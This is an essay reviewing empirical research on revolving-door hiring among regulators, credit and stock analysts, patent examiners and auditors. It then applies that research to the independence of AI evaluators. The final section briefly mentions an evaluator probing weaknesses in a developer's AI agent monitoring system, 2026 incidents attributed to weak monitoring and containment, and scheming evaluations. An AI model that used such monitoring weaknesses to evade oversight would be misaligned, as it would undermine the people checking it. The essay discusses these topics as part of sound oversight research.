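Evidence from banking covers a larger workforce but offers less insight into individual decisions. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of federal and state bank regulators through a large sample of public CVs. The net flow of workers into regulatory agencies rose in downturns and fell in booms, mainly because more regulators left for private jobs during booms. The profits, asset quality and failure rates of local banks also affected these flows.

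Lucca and colleagues found that regulators had been staying in their jobs for shorter periods over time, especially the better educated ones. Both patterns fit Bond and Glode's model, in which regulatory agencies lose talented staff during booms.

They also compared staff movement with enforcement actions across states. If banks mainly used jobs to repay favours, departures should be most common where regulators had been lenient, but if banks wanted expertise, departures should be more common where enforcement was intense, because more banks would need help dealing with it. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) places the study among those in which private employers hire strict officials, which favours the second explanation.

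A comparison across states can't show that the individuals who left were the strict ones. A lenient examiner might find it easiest to get a job when her stricter colleagues had made everyone with her experience valuable. The pattern also fits Zheng's theory that officials create demand for their own expertise. If that theory is right, some of the enforcement may have done more for their careers than for the public.

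*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied the firms that hire former regulators. Between 2001 and 2015, the average number of top executives with regulatory experience at a financial firm rose by 24%. In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, its measured risk fell significantly and its risk management increased. The effect was greatest for hires from prudential regulators, which directly monitor how much risk a financial firm takes.

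This suggests that the firms were hiring partly for skill. Firms that wanted only influence or to return favours would have had no obvious reason to become safer. But a firm that had already decided to reduce its risk might hire a former regulator to help, so the new executive may not have caused the change. The study also does not show how she had treated the firm when she supervised it.

### Officials who keep their pay below a threshold

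Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for signs that officials were protecting their job prospects while still in government, whereas most studies identify people as part of the revolving door only after they leave. The study used a federal law that bars senior officials, for one year after leaving, from contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf and from representing or advising foreign entities. The law defines seniority by basic salary, excluding bonuses and local supplements, and in 2021 the threshold was $172,400.

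Suppose that in 2021 an official earned $170,000 and could have had a raise to $175,000, which would have made her subject to the one-year ban. If she hoped to join a law firm that would want her to deal with her former agency, she might have been better off without the raise. When many officials think this way, salaries bunch just below the threshold and few fall just above it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated how salaries would have been distributed without the ban and compared that with the actual distribution.

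They say their data cover 22 million federal employees between 2004 and 2021. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of an earlier draft, refers to 23 million employee-year observations, which would count a person who stayed for ten years ten times. The number of people is therefore probably much smaller than 22 million.

They found significant bunching in 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises banks. They estimated that 49% of staff in those agencies responded to the incentive and gave up an average of $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary. The agencies tended to be more independent than others and to deal with high-paying industries.

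Several checks support their interpretation:

- The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013, and its salaries bunched below the threshold only from 2014.
- In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a reform of financial regulation, told 25 agencies to write 451 new rules. Bunching in the affected agencies then rose by 6% to 10%.
- Officials just below the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than others earlier in their careers, but accepted fewer promotions as they came close to it.
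- They were more likely to leave the government and, if they left, more likely to become lobbyists.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, add that officials' responsibilities do not change materially at the threshold, so the salary pattern is less likely to reflect only a difficult step in the career ladder. Together, the checks are good evidence that many officials think about outside jobs well before they leave and will accept lower salaries to keep those jobs open to them.

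#### What rules these officials write

It is harder to show that such officials are lenient. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that a typical agency with bunching issued 8.9 fewer rules than other agencies, and that its rules required 9.5 million fewer forms and 2.1 million fewer hours of paperwork. They consider this more consistent with capture than with the idea that officials build their reputations through strictness.

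But agencies with bunching differ from the rest in many other ways, including their independence and the industries they regulate. An agency that distributes government funds may need fewer rules than one that protects the environment. A shorter form can also be an improvement. The comparison between agencies is therefore weak evidence that job prospects make officials lenient.

The estimates also changed between drafts. In the version that Drexel LeBow summarised in April 2023, the researchers found bunching in 13 agencies, where 32% of staff gave up about 5% of their pay. By October the figures were 33 agencies, 49% and 7.4%, while the estimated reduction in paperwork forms had dropped from 51 million to 9.5 million. Both drafts reached the same conclusion, but the exact size of the effects is very uncertain. Xiao (2025) lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*.

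#### The change at the SEC in 2014

Kalmenovitz and colleagues have better causal evidence from the SEC. When the ban began to apply there in 2014, it made outside jobs less valuable only for lawyers above the salary threshold. Those lawyers increased their enforcement activity relative to lawyers below the threshold, as the rent-seeking hypothesis predicts. The human-capital hypothesis predicts the opposite, because a record of tough enforcement had become less useful to them.

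This comparison deals with selection better than deHaan and colleagues could, because the law changed the incentives of people who already worked at the SEC. Selection could still have affected it if the lawyers who most wanted outside jobs left before the ban took effect or kept their salaries below the threshold, since the lawyers above it would then have been less interested in leaving. Others may have worked harder because they now expected to stay and wanted a promotion, even if they had never done a company a favour.

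The ban also affects some outside jobs more than others. A former official could not contact her old colleagues for a year, but she could still advise clients behind the scenes, so her technical knowledge kept much of its value. The 2014 change therefore mainly shows what happens when connections become less valuable, and connections are the part of a job prospect most likely to encourage leniency. A rule that made expertise less valuable might have a different effect.

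The two SEC studies may both be right, since they cover different periods and different stages of enforcement. deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pressed a case after the SEC had filed it, in data that ended years before the ban. Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured how much enforcement lawyers undertook. A lawyer who could bring ten cases but brings only six, and wins severe penalties in all six, would look strict by the first measure and lenient by the second.

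## Evidence from people hired by the party they judged

Unlike the SEC's trial lawyers, some credit analysts and stock analysts go to work for businesses they have judged themselves. Patent examiners often join law firms whose applications they have decided. Researchers have found signs that people in all three professions favoured their future employers, but those who did were sometimes better than their colleagues at the rest of their work.

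### How credit ratings work

Moody's, one of the largest credit rating agencies, rates debt on a scale of 21 steps, called notches, from Aaa (the safest) down to C. Ratings affect how much investors will pay for the debt, and the business that issues it usually pays for the rating.

At Moody's, according to Kempf, a lead analyst meets the customer, asks for information and studies it with colleagues. She then proposes and defends a rating before a committee whose members she helps choose. The committee decides, and Moody's usually publishes the names of the lead analyst and a senior colleague with the rating.

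A lead analyst can therefore influence a rating without having the final word. Kempf cites research on corporate bonds that attributes 30% of the variation in a company's ratings to the individual analysts who handled them.

### Two agencies' ratings of the same company

If an analyst raises a company's rating and then takes a job there, she may have done the company a favour, or the company may have become safer. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) separates these explanations by comparing her ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company. Analysts at those agencies should also notice if the company becomes safer, but they are not about to work for it.

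The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. In this made-up example, a higher number means a better rating.

| Who rated the company | Earlier rating | Rating just before the analyst left | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The departing analyst's agency | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| Another agency | 11 | 12 | +1 |
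| Gap between the agencies | 1 | 2 | +1 |

The departing analyst's agency raised the company's rating by two notches. The other agency raised it by one, which suggests that the company had improved, so the estimated favour is the one-notch difference between the two increases. A researcher who looked only at the analyst's agency would have estimated the favour at two notches. A researcher who compared only the two agencies' final ratings would have made the same error, because the analyst's agency already rated the company one notch higher at the start.

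Cornaggia and colleagues found that departing analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers. They found no evidence that the same analysts inflated the ratings of other firms they covered, so it is unlikely that the analysts had just become more generous to everyone before leaving.

The average effect was modest, but it could hide a serious distortion at a few companies. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) puts it at roughly 10% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. If the standard deviation were three notches, the average favour would be 0.3 notches. That average could arise if three in ten departing analysts added a full notch and the rest added nothing.

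The method assumes that the two agencies' ratings would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This assumption could fail if the departing analyst's agency learned some good news first, in which case her higher rating would have been more accurate. Cornaggia and colleagues checked the ratings against market-based measures of credit quality and found that the departing analysts' inflated ratings had become less informative.

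That check doesn't prove the analysts knowingly traded ratings for jobs. An analyst who comes to admire a company may sincerely overrate it and then apply to work there. Either way, the rating misleads investors who rely on it.

### Accurate analysts and investment banks

Kempf's study, published in its final form in 2020, covers a different market. She followed 245 Moody's analysts who rated securities backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages, student loans and car loans. Investment banks underwrite these securities, meaning they arrange the deals and sell the securities to investors. Her data link the analysts to 24,406 ratings of securities issued between 2000 and 2009.

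Kempf reports that 27% of the analysts left for a prestigious investment bank that underwrote deals rated by Moody's. This includes the 13% of all the analysts who joined a bank whose deals they had rated themselves.

Kempf judged each analyst's accuracy by how far the analyst's ratings changed over the next three years. A separate team at Moody's makes these changes, so analysts can't protect their records by leaving inaccurate ratings in place. The average change was 2.69 notches, although the median was zero. Because some securities are harder to rate than others, Kempf compared analysts who had rated the same type of security in the same half-year.

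More accurate analysts were more likely to join the banks. In any half-year, an analyst had about a 7% chance of joining one by the end of the following half-year. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than her peers had a chance 5.5 percentage points higher, an increase of 78%. The link also held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' actual losses, which Moody's staff could not influence.

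A bank can't know how well a rating will hold up over three years, so it must recognise good analysts in some other way. Kempf suggests that bankers notice how well analysts prepare and what questions they ask, and hear about other analysts from colleagues. She found similar results when she measured accuracy over one year.

#### Did the prospect of a job cause the accuracy?

The banks may have hired people who were already good at their work. Kempf therefore examined whether the same analysts' accuracy changed when their chances of a banking job changed. One test used sudden changes in the banks' demand for staff. Another used the departures of analysts who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different securities, since a former colleague at a bank may help an analyst get hired there. When the likelihood of a banking job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38%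 to 44%.

The 2017 draft describes such a test in more detail. Suppose a bank starts to underwrite securities backed by student loans but not car loans. The student-loan analysts now have better job prospects, and the car-loan analysts can serve as a comparison group. Kempf found 18 cases of a bank entering a market in this way. The two groups had been about equally accurate beforehand, but in the half-year of the announcement and the one after it, analysts in the affected market issued ratings that were about one notch more accurate.

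The improvement came almost entirely from analysts whose background made a move to banking more likely, such as those with less work experience and no graduate degree. If the new bank had changed the market in some other way, perhaps by bringing deals that were easier to rate, every analyst who covered the market should have improved. The difference between analysts is therefore better evidence for the human-capital hypothesis than the records of the SEC lawyers, which could not show whether job prospects had changed anyone's work.

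The effect may not have lasted. Between 2010 and 2012, after the Dodd-Frank Act introduced rules on analysts' moves, analysts who left for banks were no more accurate than those who stayed. Kempf suggests that the rules, or the stigma that had developed around such moves, may have weakened the incentive. However, banks issued so few of these securities in those years that a real difference would have been hard to detect.

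#### Ratings of the future employer

Kempf measured optimism by comparing Moody's rating of a deal with the average rating from S&P and Fitch. Optimism improved an analyst's chances of being hired only at banks whose deals she had recently rated. Even there, its effect in the 2017 draft was about a quarter of the effect of accuracy (3.0% against 12.1% for a difference of one standard deviation).

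In Kempf's 2016 draft, departing analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately than their colleagues did during their last year at Moody's. Before that year, according to ProMarket, they had rated their future employers about as accurately as other analysts. This timing suggests a favour to the future employer more than a long-standing bias towards it.

### How accuracy and favour can coexist

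An analyst can be unusually accurate overall and still favour one bank, because that bank's deals are a small part of her work. In Kempf's data, future employers' securities made up less than 10% of what the departing analysts rated.

Suppose an analyst rates 100 securities, eight of them from the bank she wants to join. Her ratings are off by an average of four notches for those eight and two notches for the other 92, so her average error is 2.16 notches. If her colleagues' average error is 2.7 notches, she is more accurate than they are overall, even though her errors are twice as large for the bank that will hire her.

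Careful work and inflated ratings can both help an analyst's career. Good work on any deal may impress every bank that hears of it, but an inflated rating pleases only the bank that benefits. An analyst who cared only about her career would therefore do best to rate nearly all deals carefully and inflate ratings only for the bank she hopes will hire her.

Kempf thinks analysts' incentive to be accurate is much stronger than their incentive to favor banks that might hire them. Of the 66 analysts who joined a prestigious bank, only 14 had rated that bank's securities during their last year at Moody's. She concludes that conflicts of interest over jobs were unlikely to have been a major cause of the poor ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and notes that other researchers have blamed the agencies' dependence on fees from the issuers they rate.

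Contact with a bank may still matter despite the figure of 14 in 66, because an analyst may deal with only a few of the banks that could hire her. Suppose each of the 66 had recently rated three banks out of 20. The three rated banks would account for 14 hires, or almost five each, and the other 17 would account for 52, or about three each. A bank would then be more likely to hire an analyst who had just rated it.

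A good average also doesn't help investors who bought the eight inflated securities. They lose money because they relied on those ratings, even if the analyst rated the other 92 carefully.

Analysts who stayed at Moody's also had a reason to be lenient. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* that Moody's was more likely to promote corporate debt analysts who were accurate, but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. A ban on outside jobs would make analysts more dependent on these promotions, so it might replace one reason for leniency with another.

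### Stock analysts

Stock analysts at brokerages and investment banks publish earnings forecasts, target share prices, and buy or sell recommendations for the companies they cover. These companies often recruit them. In *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, Lourie (2019) studied what analysts wrote in the year before they joined a company they covered. An early version of the study included 299 analysts.

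In that final year, all three kinds of judgement shifted in ways that suggested the analysts were trying to please their future employers. *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2014), a working paper by Lourie, compared these analysts with others, so a general rise in optimism about the stock market would not explain the shift.

Lourie also found, as Kempf describes it, that these analysts became more pessimistic about other firms. Credit analysts, by contrast, treated other firms normally. The added pessimism affects how to measure a favour. If an analyst raises her view of her future employer by one step and lowers her view of other firms by one step, the gap grows by two steps, but only one of those is generosity to the employer.

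Analysts can favour a company with pessimistic forecasts as well as optimistic ones, so a test for bias has to look for both. Kempf cites research by Horton, Serafeim and Wu on analysts who forecast the earnings of banks that might later employ them. Their forecasts for these banks tended to be optimistic at the start of the year and pessimistic towards the end, more so than their forecasts for other firms. A high forecast makes a bank look promising, while a low one shortly before the results lets it report better earnings than expected.

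More recent work extends the finding to employers that the analyst never rated. IR Impact's *Sell-side analysts positive on buy-side holdings in year before career transition* (2021) describes a study by Biwen Zhang of analysts who left to work for investors. In the year before moving, these analysts wrote more favourably about shares in which their future employer had a large position. The effect was concentrated in smaller companies and those that few other analysts covered, where one person's opinion has more influence on the price.

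Zhang's result could partly reflect shared taste, since a fund may prefer to hire people who admire the companies it owns. But taste alone doesn't easily explain why the analysts were most favourable where their opinion could help the fund most.

Some employers hire weak analysts who favoured them. Kempf cites a study by Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, which found that analysts whom companies appointed as independent directors had been overly sympathetic to management and had performed worse than their peers. A company that wants an agreeable director needs forecasting skill less than a bank needs someone who understands how to rate its deals.

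### Patent examiners

A patent examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent. Inventors usually hire a law firm to file the application and argue their case to the examiner. Tabakovic and Wollmann studied more than a million applications to the United States patent office between 2001 and 2015, and traced examiners who later joined these law firms.

A patent firm has more to gain from leniency than a firm that defends clients against the SEC, because a granted patent helps justify the fees the inventor pays. The patent firm also knows which examiner made the decision, because each letter from the patent office prominently displays the names of the examiner and the firm.

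Patent examiners have the discretion to do favours and a financial reason to do so. Supervisors have to review junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a "rubber stamp". In 2024, an examiner with two years' experience typically earned about $75,000 to $104,000 a year. A patent attorney could start on as much as $160,000.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. In their strictest comparison, which accounts for examiners who are generous to everyone and firms that file unusually good applications, the difference was 8.5 percentage points. This figure reflects examiners' extra generosity to their future employers.

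Examiners could hardly have produced this result by choosing easy applications from firms they favoured, because the office sends each application to a group of specialists in the technology and then assigns it to one of them more or less at random.

#### Firms that might have hired the examiner

Most studies of favours look only at the employer a person eventually joined. Tabakovic and Wollmann also wanted to know how examiners treated firms where they had hoped to work. The researchers could not observe those hopes, so they used location as a proxy, assuming that someone who took a job in Chicago had probably considered other firms there.

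Examiners' grant rates were 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers call this somewhat stronger evidence of capture than the result for the hiring firms. An examiner's personal liking for one firm would not explain why she was generous to its neighbours.

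A firm's choice of whom to hire could also make honest decisions look like favours. Suppose ten examiners honestly assess a firm's applications, and by chance one of them approves more than the rest. If the firm then hires that examiner because it thinks well of her, her approvals will look like favours.

Two other tests make it less likely that firms were merely choosing from examiners who had happened to be generous. One compared years when private employers were hiring strongly with years when they were not. Examiners' grant rates were 16 percentage points higher for their future employers in strong years, compared with 7.4 points higher in weak years. We would expect this if examiners were most careful to please firms when jobs were available. It is hard to explain by firms' choices alone, because firms are least able to be selective in a boom, yet the gap doubled.

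The other test used the location of each examiner's university. People often look for work near their old university, and examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near the university they had attended. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. Examiners chose their universities before they saw any firm's applications, so the quality of those applications can't have caused the preference.

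#### The quality of the favoured patents

Granting more patents would do no harm if the additional inventions deserved them. Tabakovic and Wollmann used citations to check whether they did, on the usual assumption that later patents cite good inventions more often. They also looked at how much examiners had narrowed each patent. A strict examiner makes the applicant add qualifying words to the claims, which define what the patent covers, or remove some claims.

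| Measure | Average for granted patents | When the firm later hired the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Citations from later patents | 11.6 | 21% to 27% fewer |
| Words added to the shortest independent claim | About 65 | 11.5 to 13.9 fewer |
| Independent claims removed | 2.1 | 0.4 to 1.4 fewer |

Favoured firms therefore got more patents, and broader ones, for inventions that later inventors cited less. The figures for claims are less reliable than those for citations because the underlying text contained errors the researchers could not correct.

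Excluding patents for future employers and their neighbours, the same examiners approved patents that received about 6% to 9% more citations than those their colleagues approved. Tabakovic and Wollmann compare this with Kempf's result for Moody's. In both cases, the people who left seem to have done better work than average except where a future job was at stake. But the examiners' approval rate for firms in general was also about 4.5 percentage points higher than their colleagues', so they were not stricter.

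The researchers don't recommend banning such moves. A ban might discourage talented people from becoming examiners, and the prospect of a better job might make examiners work harder even as it biases them. They also doubt that the bias requires a bargain, since an examiner may avoid annoying a person she will soon ask for a job.

### Former auditors in senior posts

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of its investors. In *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, Menon and Williams (2004) used data from 1998 and 1999 to study companies that employed a former partner of their current audit firm as a senior officer or director.

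They looked for unusual accruals, the part of a company's profit for which cash has not yet changed hands. If a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts towards December's profit. Such entries are legitimate but involve judgement, so managers can use them to make profits look better or worse. Researchers use a statistical model to estimate a company's normal accruals, and call the difference between the actual and estimated figures abnormal.

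Menon and Williams measured abnormal accruals, the gap between a company's actual and expected accruals, both with and without direction. If one company's accruals are $2 million above the expected level and another's are $2 million below it, the average gap is zero with direction and $2 million without it. Companies with former audit partners had larger abnormal accruals on both measures, meaning that their accounts departed further from the expected pattern and tilted more toward higher profits.

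This suggests that auditors may have been too trusting of a former partner, or that the partner knew how to get a doubtful figure past them. It is weak evidence of how the partner had behaved as an auditor, because the study covered companies where he already worked. The mechanism is closer to former SEC lawyers influencing their old colleagues than to a credit analyst favouring a company before moving there.

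Companies with complicated accounts might also be more likely both to recruit a former partner and to have unusual accruals. Menon and Williams adjusted for other factors that could affect accruals, but they could not assign former partners to companies at random.

Geiger (2002) told the SEC about a study with a more closely matched comparison, among companies that had all hired a finance chief or another senior person responsible for financial reporting. Companies that recruited from their current audit firm had larger abnormal accruals than those that recruited from elsewhere. A recent change of finance staff can't explain the difference, since all the companies had made one. Geiger supported limits on such hiring but acknowledged that the research could not test whether a limit would work.

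### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Studies of the revolving door disagree in large part because they compare different things. Kempf points out that researchers tend to find good effects when they look at everyone who leaves, whether or not the person had dealt with the new employer, as in the study of SEC lawyers. They tend to find capture when they look at how people treated the particular employer they later joined, as in the studies of corporate credit ratings, stock analysts and patents. She found both results in her own data.

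The two kinds of finding are therefore compatible. An agency's departing staff could have been its most accurate and still have gone easy on their next employers.

The type of employer also matters. Investment banks have good reason to value accuracy, because they design securities with a rating in mind and need people who understand ratings. A manufacturer that hires its credit or stock analyst may care more about her contacts among investors, so favours might help her prospects more than accuracy would, compared with an analyst hoping to join a bank. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

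#### Unknown dates

Researchers know when a person changed jobs, but not when she began to hope for the new one. Many of these studies look for favours in the last year or so before the move, which can lead them to overstate or understate the effect.

Averaging over the year could understate an analyst's favouritism in the study. If her talks with a company began only three months before she left, and she favoured it by one notch during those months, the average would be only a quarter of a notch.

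Difference-in-differences measures changes in favouritism, so it can miss favouritism that was there from the start. If the analyst had wanted the job for years, she might already have been favouring her future employer in the earlier period, which serves as the baseline. In the table of two agencies' ratings, the gap between them grew from one notch to two. If she had already been adding a notch in the earlier period, the gap would have been two notches at both dates, and the method would have estimated no favouritism.

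There are also two possible explanations when an analyst becomes more favourable to her future employer near the end of her old job. She may have begun to favour the company when a job there became a real possibility, or the company may have approached her because she had recently become more positive about it. Records of when companies first contacted analysts would help to distinguish these explanations, but employers rarely publish them.

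#### Few movers

Often only a few people join a party they have just judged, even when there are many judgements. Kempf's data included more than 24,000 ratings, but her estimate of how banks reward recent favours rests on 14 analysts. One or two unusual careers could change that estimate noticeably, and the thousands of other ratings do little to reduce that risk.

The patent study is much stronger in this respect. The 26 cities that most often recruited examiners account for more than 870 moves, and several independent tests gave similar results. However, the study was still a working paper as of its July 2024 revision, and one official makes most of the decision on a patent, unlike on a rating.

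Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners were lenient towards many neighbouring firms that did not hire them, which also supports the worry that studies miss favours to firms that never made a job offer.

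## Which evidence applies to AI evaluators

No published study appears to have measured whether the hope of a job at a developer changes how AI evaluators judge its models. Evidence from other professions is mixed. SEC lawyers who joined specialist defence firms had tougher court records, while some credit analysts favoured the companies that later hired them. Which result is the better guide depends on whether an evaluator's position is more like an SEC lawyer's or a credit analyst's.

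### Writing on evaluators' careers

Most writing on the independence of AI auditors concerns conflicts of interest other than the revolving door. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) singles out auditors who also work as consultants. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, worry mainly about who pays, because a developer that chooses its own evaluator can shop around for a lenient one. The published parts of Apollo Research's conflict-of-interest policy cover fees and financial interests but don't mention future jobs. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends borrowing cooling-off periods from established industries for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

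*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), comes closest to addressing the question. They warn that evaluators may soften findings if they depend on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff. They think a cooling-off period would give evaluators less reason to soften findings in the hope of a later job, but would also make them harder to recruit. They cite rules from nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing, but offer no data on AI evaluators.

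*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a forum post by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, takes a harsher view. It argues that criticising developers may directly hurt evaluators' careers, because the two kinds of organisation offer overlapping career prospects. The adviser knows of one Apollo employee who left for Google DeepMind. The post also reports that unnamed insiders feared losing access to models if they spoke against developers in public, but this is evidence about access rather than jobs.

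One reader replied that revolving doors are normal where expertise is rare, as at the SEC, and that critics should point to specific bad decisions instead of associations between people. That demand is fair, although SEC lawyers and AI evaluators leave for different kinds of employers.

### Five features compared

| Feature | SEC trial lawyers | Credit analysts | AI evaluators | Basis for the AI entry |
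|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person judge the likely employer? | No, law firms hire them | Sometimes | Often | Documented for organisations, inferred for individuals |
| How many rival employers are there? | Many law firms | Many companies, fewer investment banks | About five frontier developers | Documented |
| Can employers link the work to one person? | Partly, since court records name the lawyers on a case | Partly, since Moody's usually names the lead analyst | The judged developer often can, its rivals less often | Partly documented |
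| Do later events expose errors? | Rarely, since most cases settle | Often, through rating changes and losses | Rarely for conclusions about safety, sooner for capability scores | Mostly inferred |
| How much discretion is there? | Probably considerable | Considerable, but a committee decides | Wide, especially in elicitation and wording | Documented |

### The employer and its rivals

A researcher who leaves METR for a frontier developer will probably join one that METR has assessed, since it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. CAISI's staff are in much the same position. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* lists CAISI's testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In this respect, evaluators who move to developers resemble credit analysts who join a company they have rated.

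We can be less certain that someone who leaves METR for a developer evaluated that developer herself, because METR keeps its evaluations separate and some staff may have had no part in a given one. If developers reward only leniency towards themselves, as the banks Kempf studied did, the worry applies more to the people who work on each evaluation than to everyone at METR.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. In the simple model of an evaluator's job prospects, being strict towards one of five developers helps her only if her prospects at each of the other four improve by more than a quarter of what she loses at the one she judged (4b > a). An SEC lawyer who offends one defence firm, by contrast, has many others to apply to.

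New laws could create more employers for AI evaluators. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a separate profession of verifiers, attracting engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Evaluators who hoped for those jobs would have less reason to please a developer, unless the new employers depended on developers for fees.

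Embedded work could have the opposite effect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports talks about barring evaluators placed inside one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. Under such a rule, an evaluator who spent a year inside one company would have little recent work on any other, and that company would know her far better than its rivals did.

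### Whose work it was, and whether it was right

Some evaluation work can be traced to one person. Charnock and colleagues describe how, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, credits the work to David Rein, so any developer that wants to hire someone good at finding weaknesses can learn Rein's name.

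Other work is much harder to trace. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on AI audits, found that over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. Actual audits may specify roles more often, because about two-thirds of those reviewed were only concepts or proposals. Confidentiality is a more lasting obstacle. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, so a researcher could hardly describe her best confidential finding in a job interview with a rival developer. The developer she tested has already seen the finding, so it is better placed to punish her for being strict than its rivals are to reward her.

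Errors in credit ratings come to light more reliably than errors in AI evaluations. Agencies revise ratings as borrowers' finances change, and top ratings on securities backed by risky mortgages fell sharply when the American housing market collapsed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), said it was "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. If a model later misbehaves in a different setting, the evaluator can truthfully say that the test didn't cover it.

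Rare disasters make it even harder to judge evaluators by outcomes. Suppose a lenient evaluator clears a model with a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe in five years is about 95%, and the developer will probably have replaced the model long before then. Strict evaluators are also hard to judge, because nobody can observe a disaster that a warning prevented.

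Serious incidents occurred in 2026, but they were a poor check on evaluators. Charnock and colleagues attribute them to weaknesses in developers' monitoring and containment, in systems that had not yet received meaningful independent scrutiny. Evaluators had therefore not issued a reassuring verdict that the incidents could contradict. Capability scores are easier to check once a model is publicly released.

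### Discretion

deHaan and colleagues assume that SEC trial lawyers can influence penalties. As they point out, there would otherwise be little point in arguing about how job prospects affect those lawyers' work. For AI evaluators the evidence is more direct, since METR's choice of scoring rule alone moved one model's time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270.

The more discretion evaluators have, the more their job prospects can affect their work, but they can use that discretion to search harder as well as to stop early. A test can also be weak for reasons the evaluator doesn't control. IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* says that Apollo, METR and CAISI lack the time and model access they need for rigorous testing. Readers of a published report may be unable to tell whether a test ended because of a deadline or because an evaluator cut it short as a favour.

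### The case for strictness

Developers benefit from people who can find faults in models. METR says in a job advertisement that several leading AI companies are building their own evaluation teams, inspired by its work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says that outside assessments can supplement developers' expertise and make their methods more independent. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff. A developer that refused to hire anyone who had criticised it would worsen its own shortage of evaluators.

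These sources document demand for skill. The idea that developers treat strict reports as a sign of skill is an inference. It is most plausible for published work, which all the developers can read. For example, a researcher who publishes a serious and previously unknown fault in one company's model also demonstrates her skill to the other four.

Researchers do notice poor testing when they can see it. In July 2025 AISI criticised many tests for scheming, citing anecdotal evidence, missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretations, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on scheming lack basic scientific rigour. An evaluator who hoped to work at DeepMind could reasonably conclude that careless work would harm her chances. But the complaint was that the tests overstated danger. Fear of similar criticism encourages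 accuracy, and could also make a cautious evaluator reluctant to publish an alarming result she couldn't fully prove.

Researchers at Cohere, which builds AI models, and several universities accused the chatbot ranking LM Arena of favouring large developers. According to BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”*, they said in a paper that LM Arena let these developers test many versions of a model privately and withdraw poor scores. By their count, Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. LM Arena denied treating anyone unfairly and said the paper contained factual errors.

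Cohere competes with the companies that it thought LM Arena had favoured, so it had a commercial reason to look for bias. Rival developers might check evaluators for bias in the same way, but this would be much harder with a confidential test of an unreleased model, because they might not know that the test had taken place.

### The case for leniency

A developer can control an evaluator's access to its models, influence what they publish and later offer them a job. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October 2026 both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

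Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

This concentration of power also weakens a safeguard that exists elsewhere. If a credit analyst inflates a rating to win a job at a bank, her manager has some reason to stop her, because the agency gains nothing from her new career. At an AI evaluator, the manager may be relieved when a researcher softens a finding to win a job at a developer, because the manager may want to keep that developer's cooperation. Redwood is partly an exception, since Buck says it does not depend heavily on official relationships with developers.

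Evaluators and developers' employees also often share social circles. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy organization, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and say they follow similar schools of thought about AI risk. Even evaluators who have never worked for a developer could therefore have what Irving calls "AI lab blinders."

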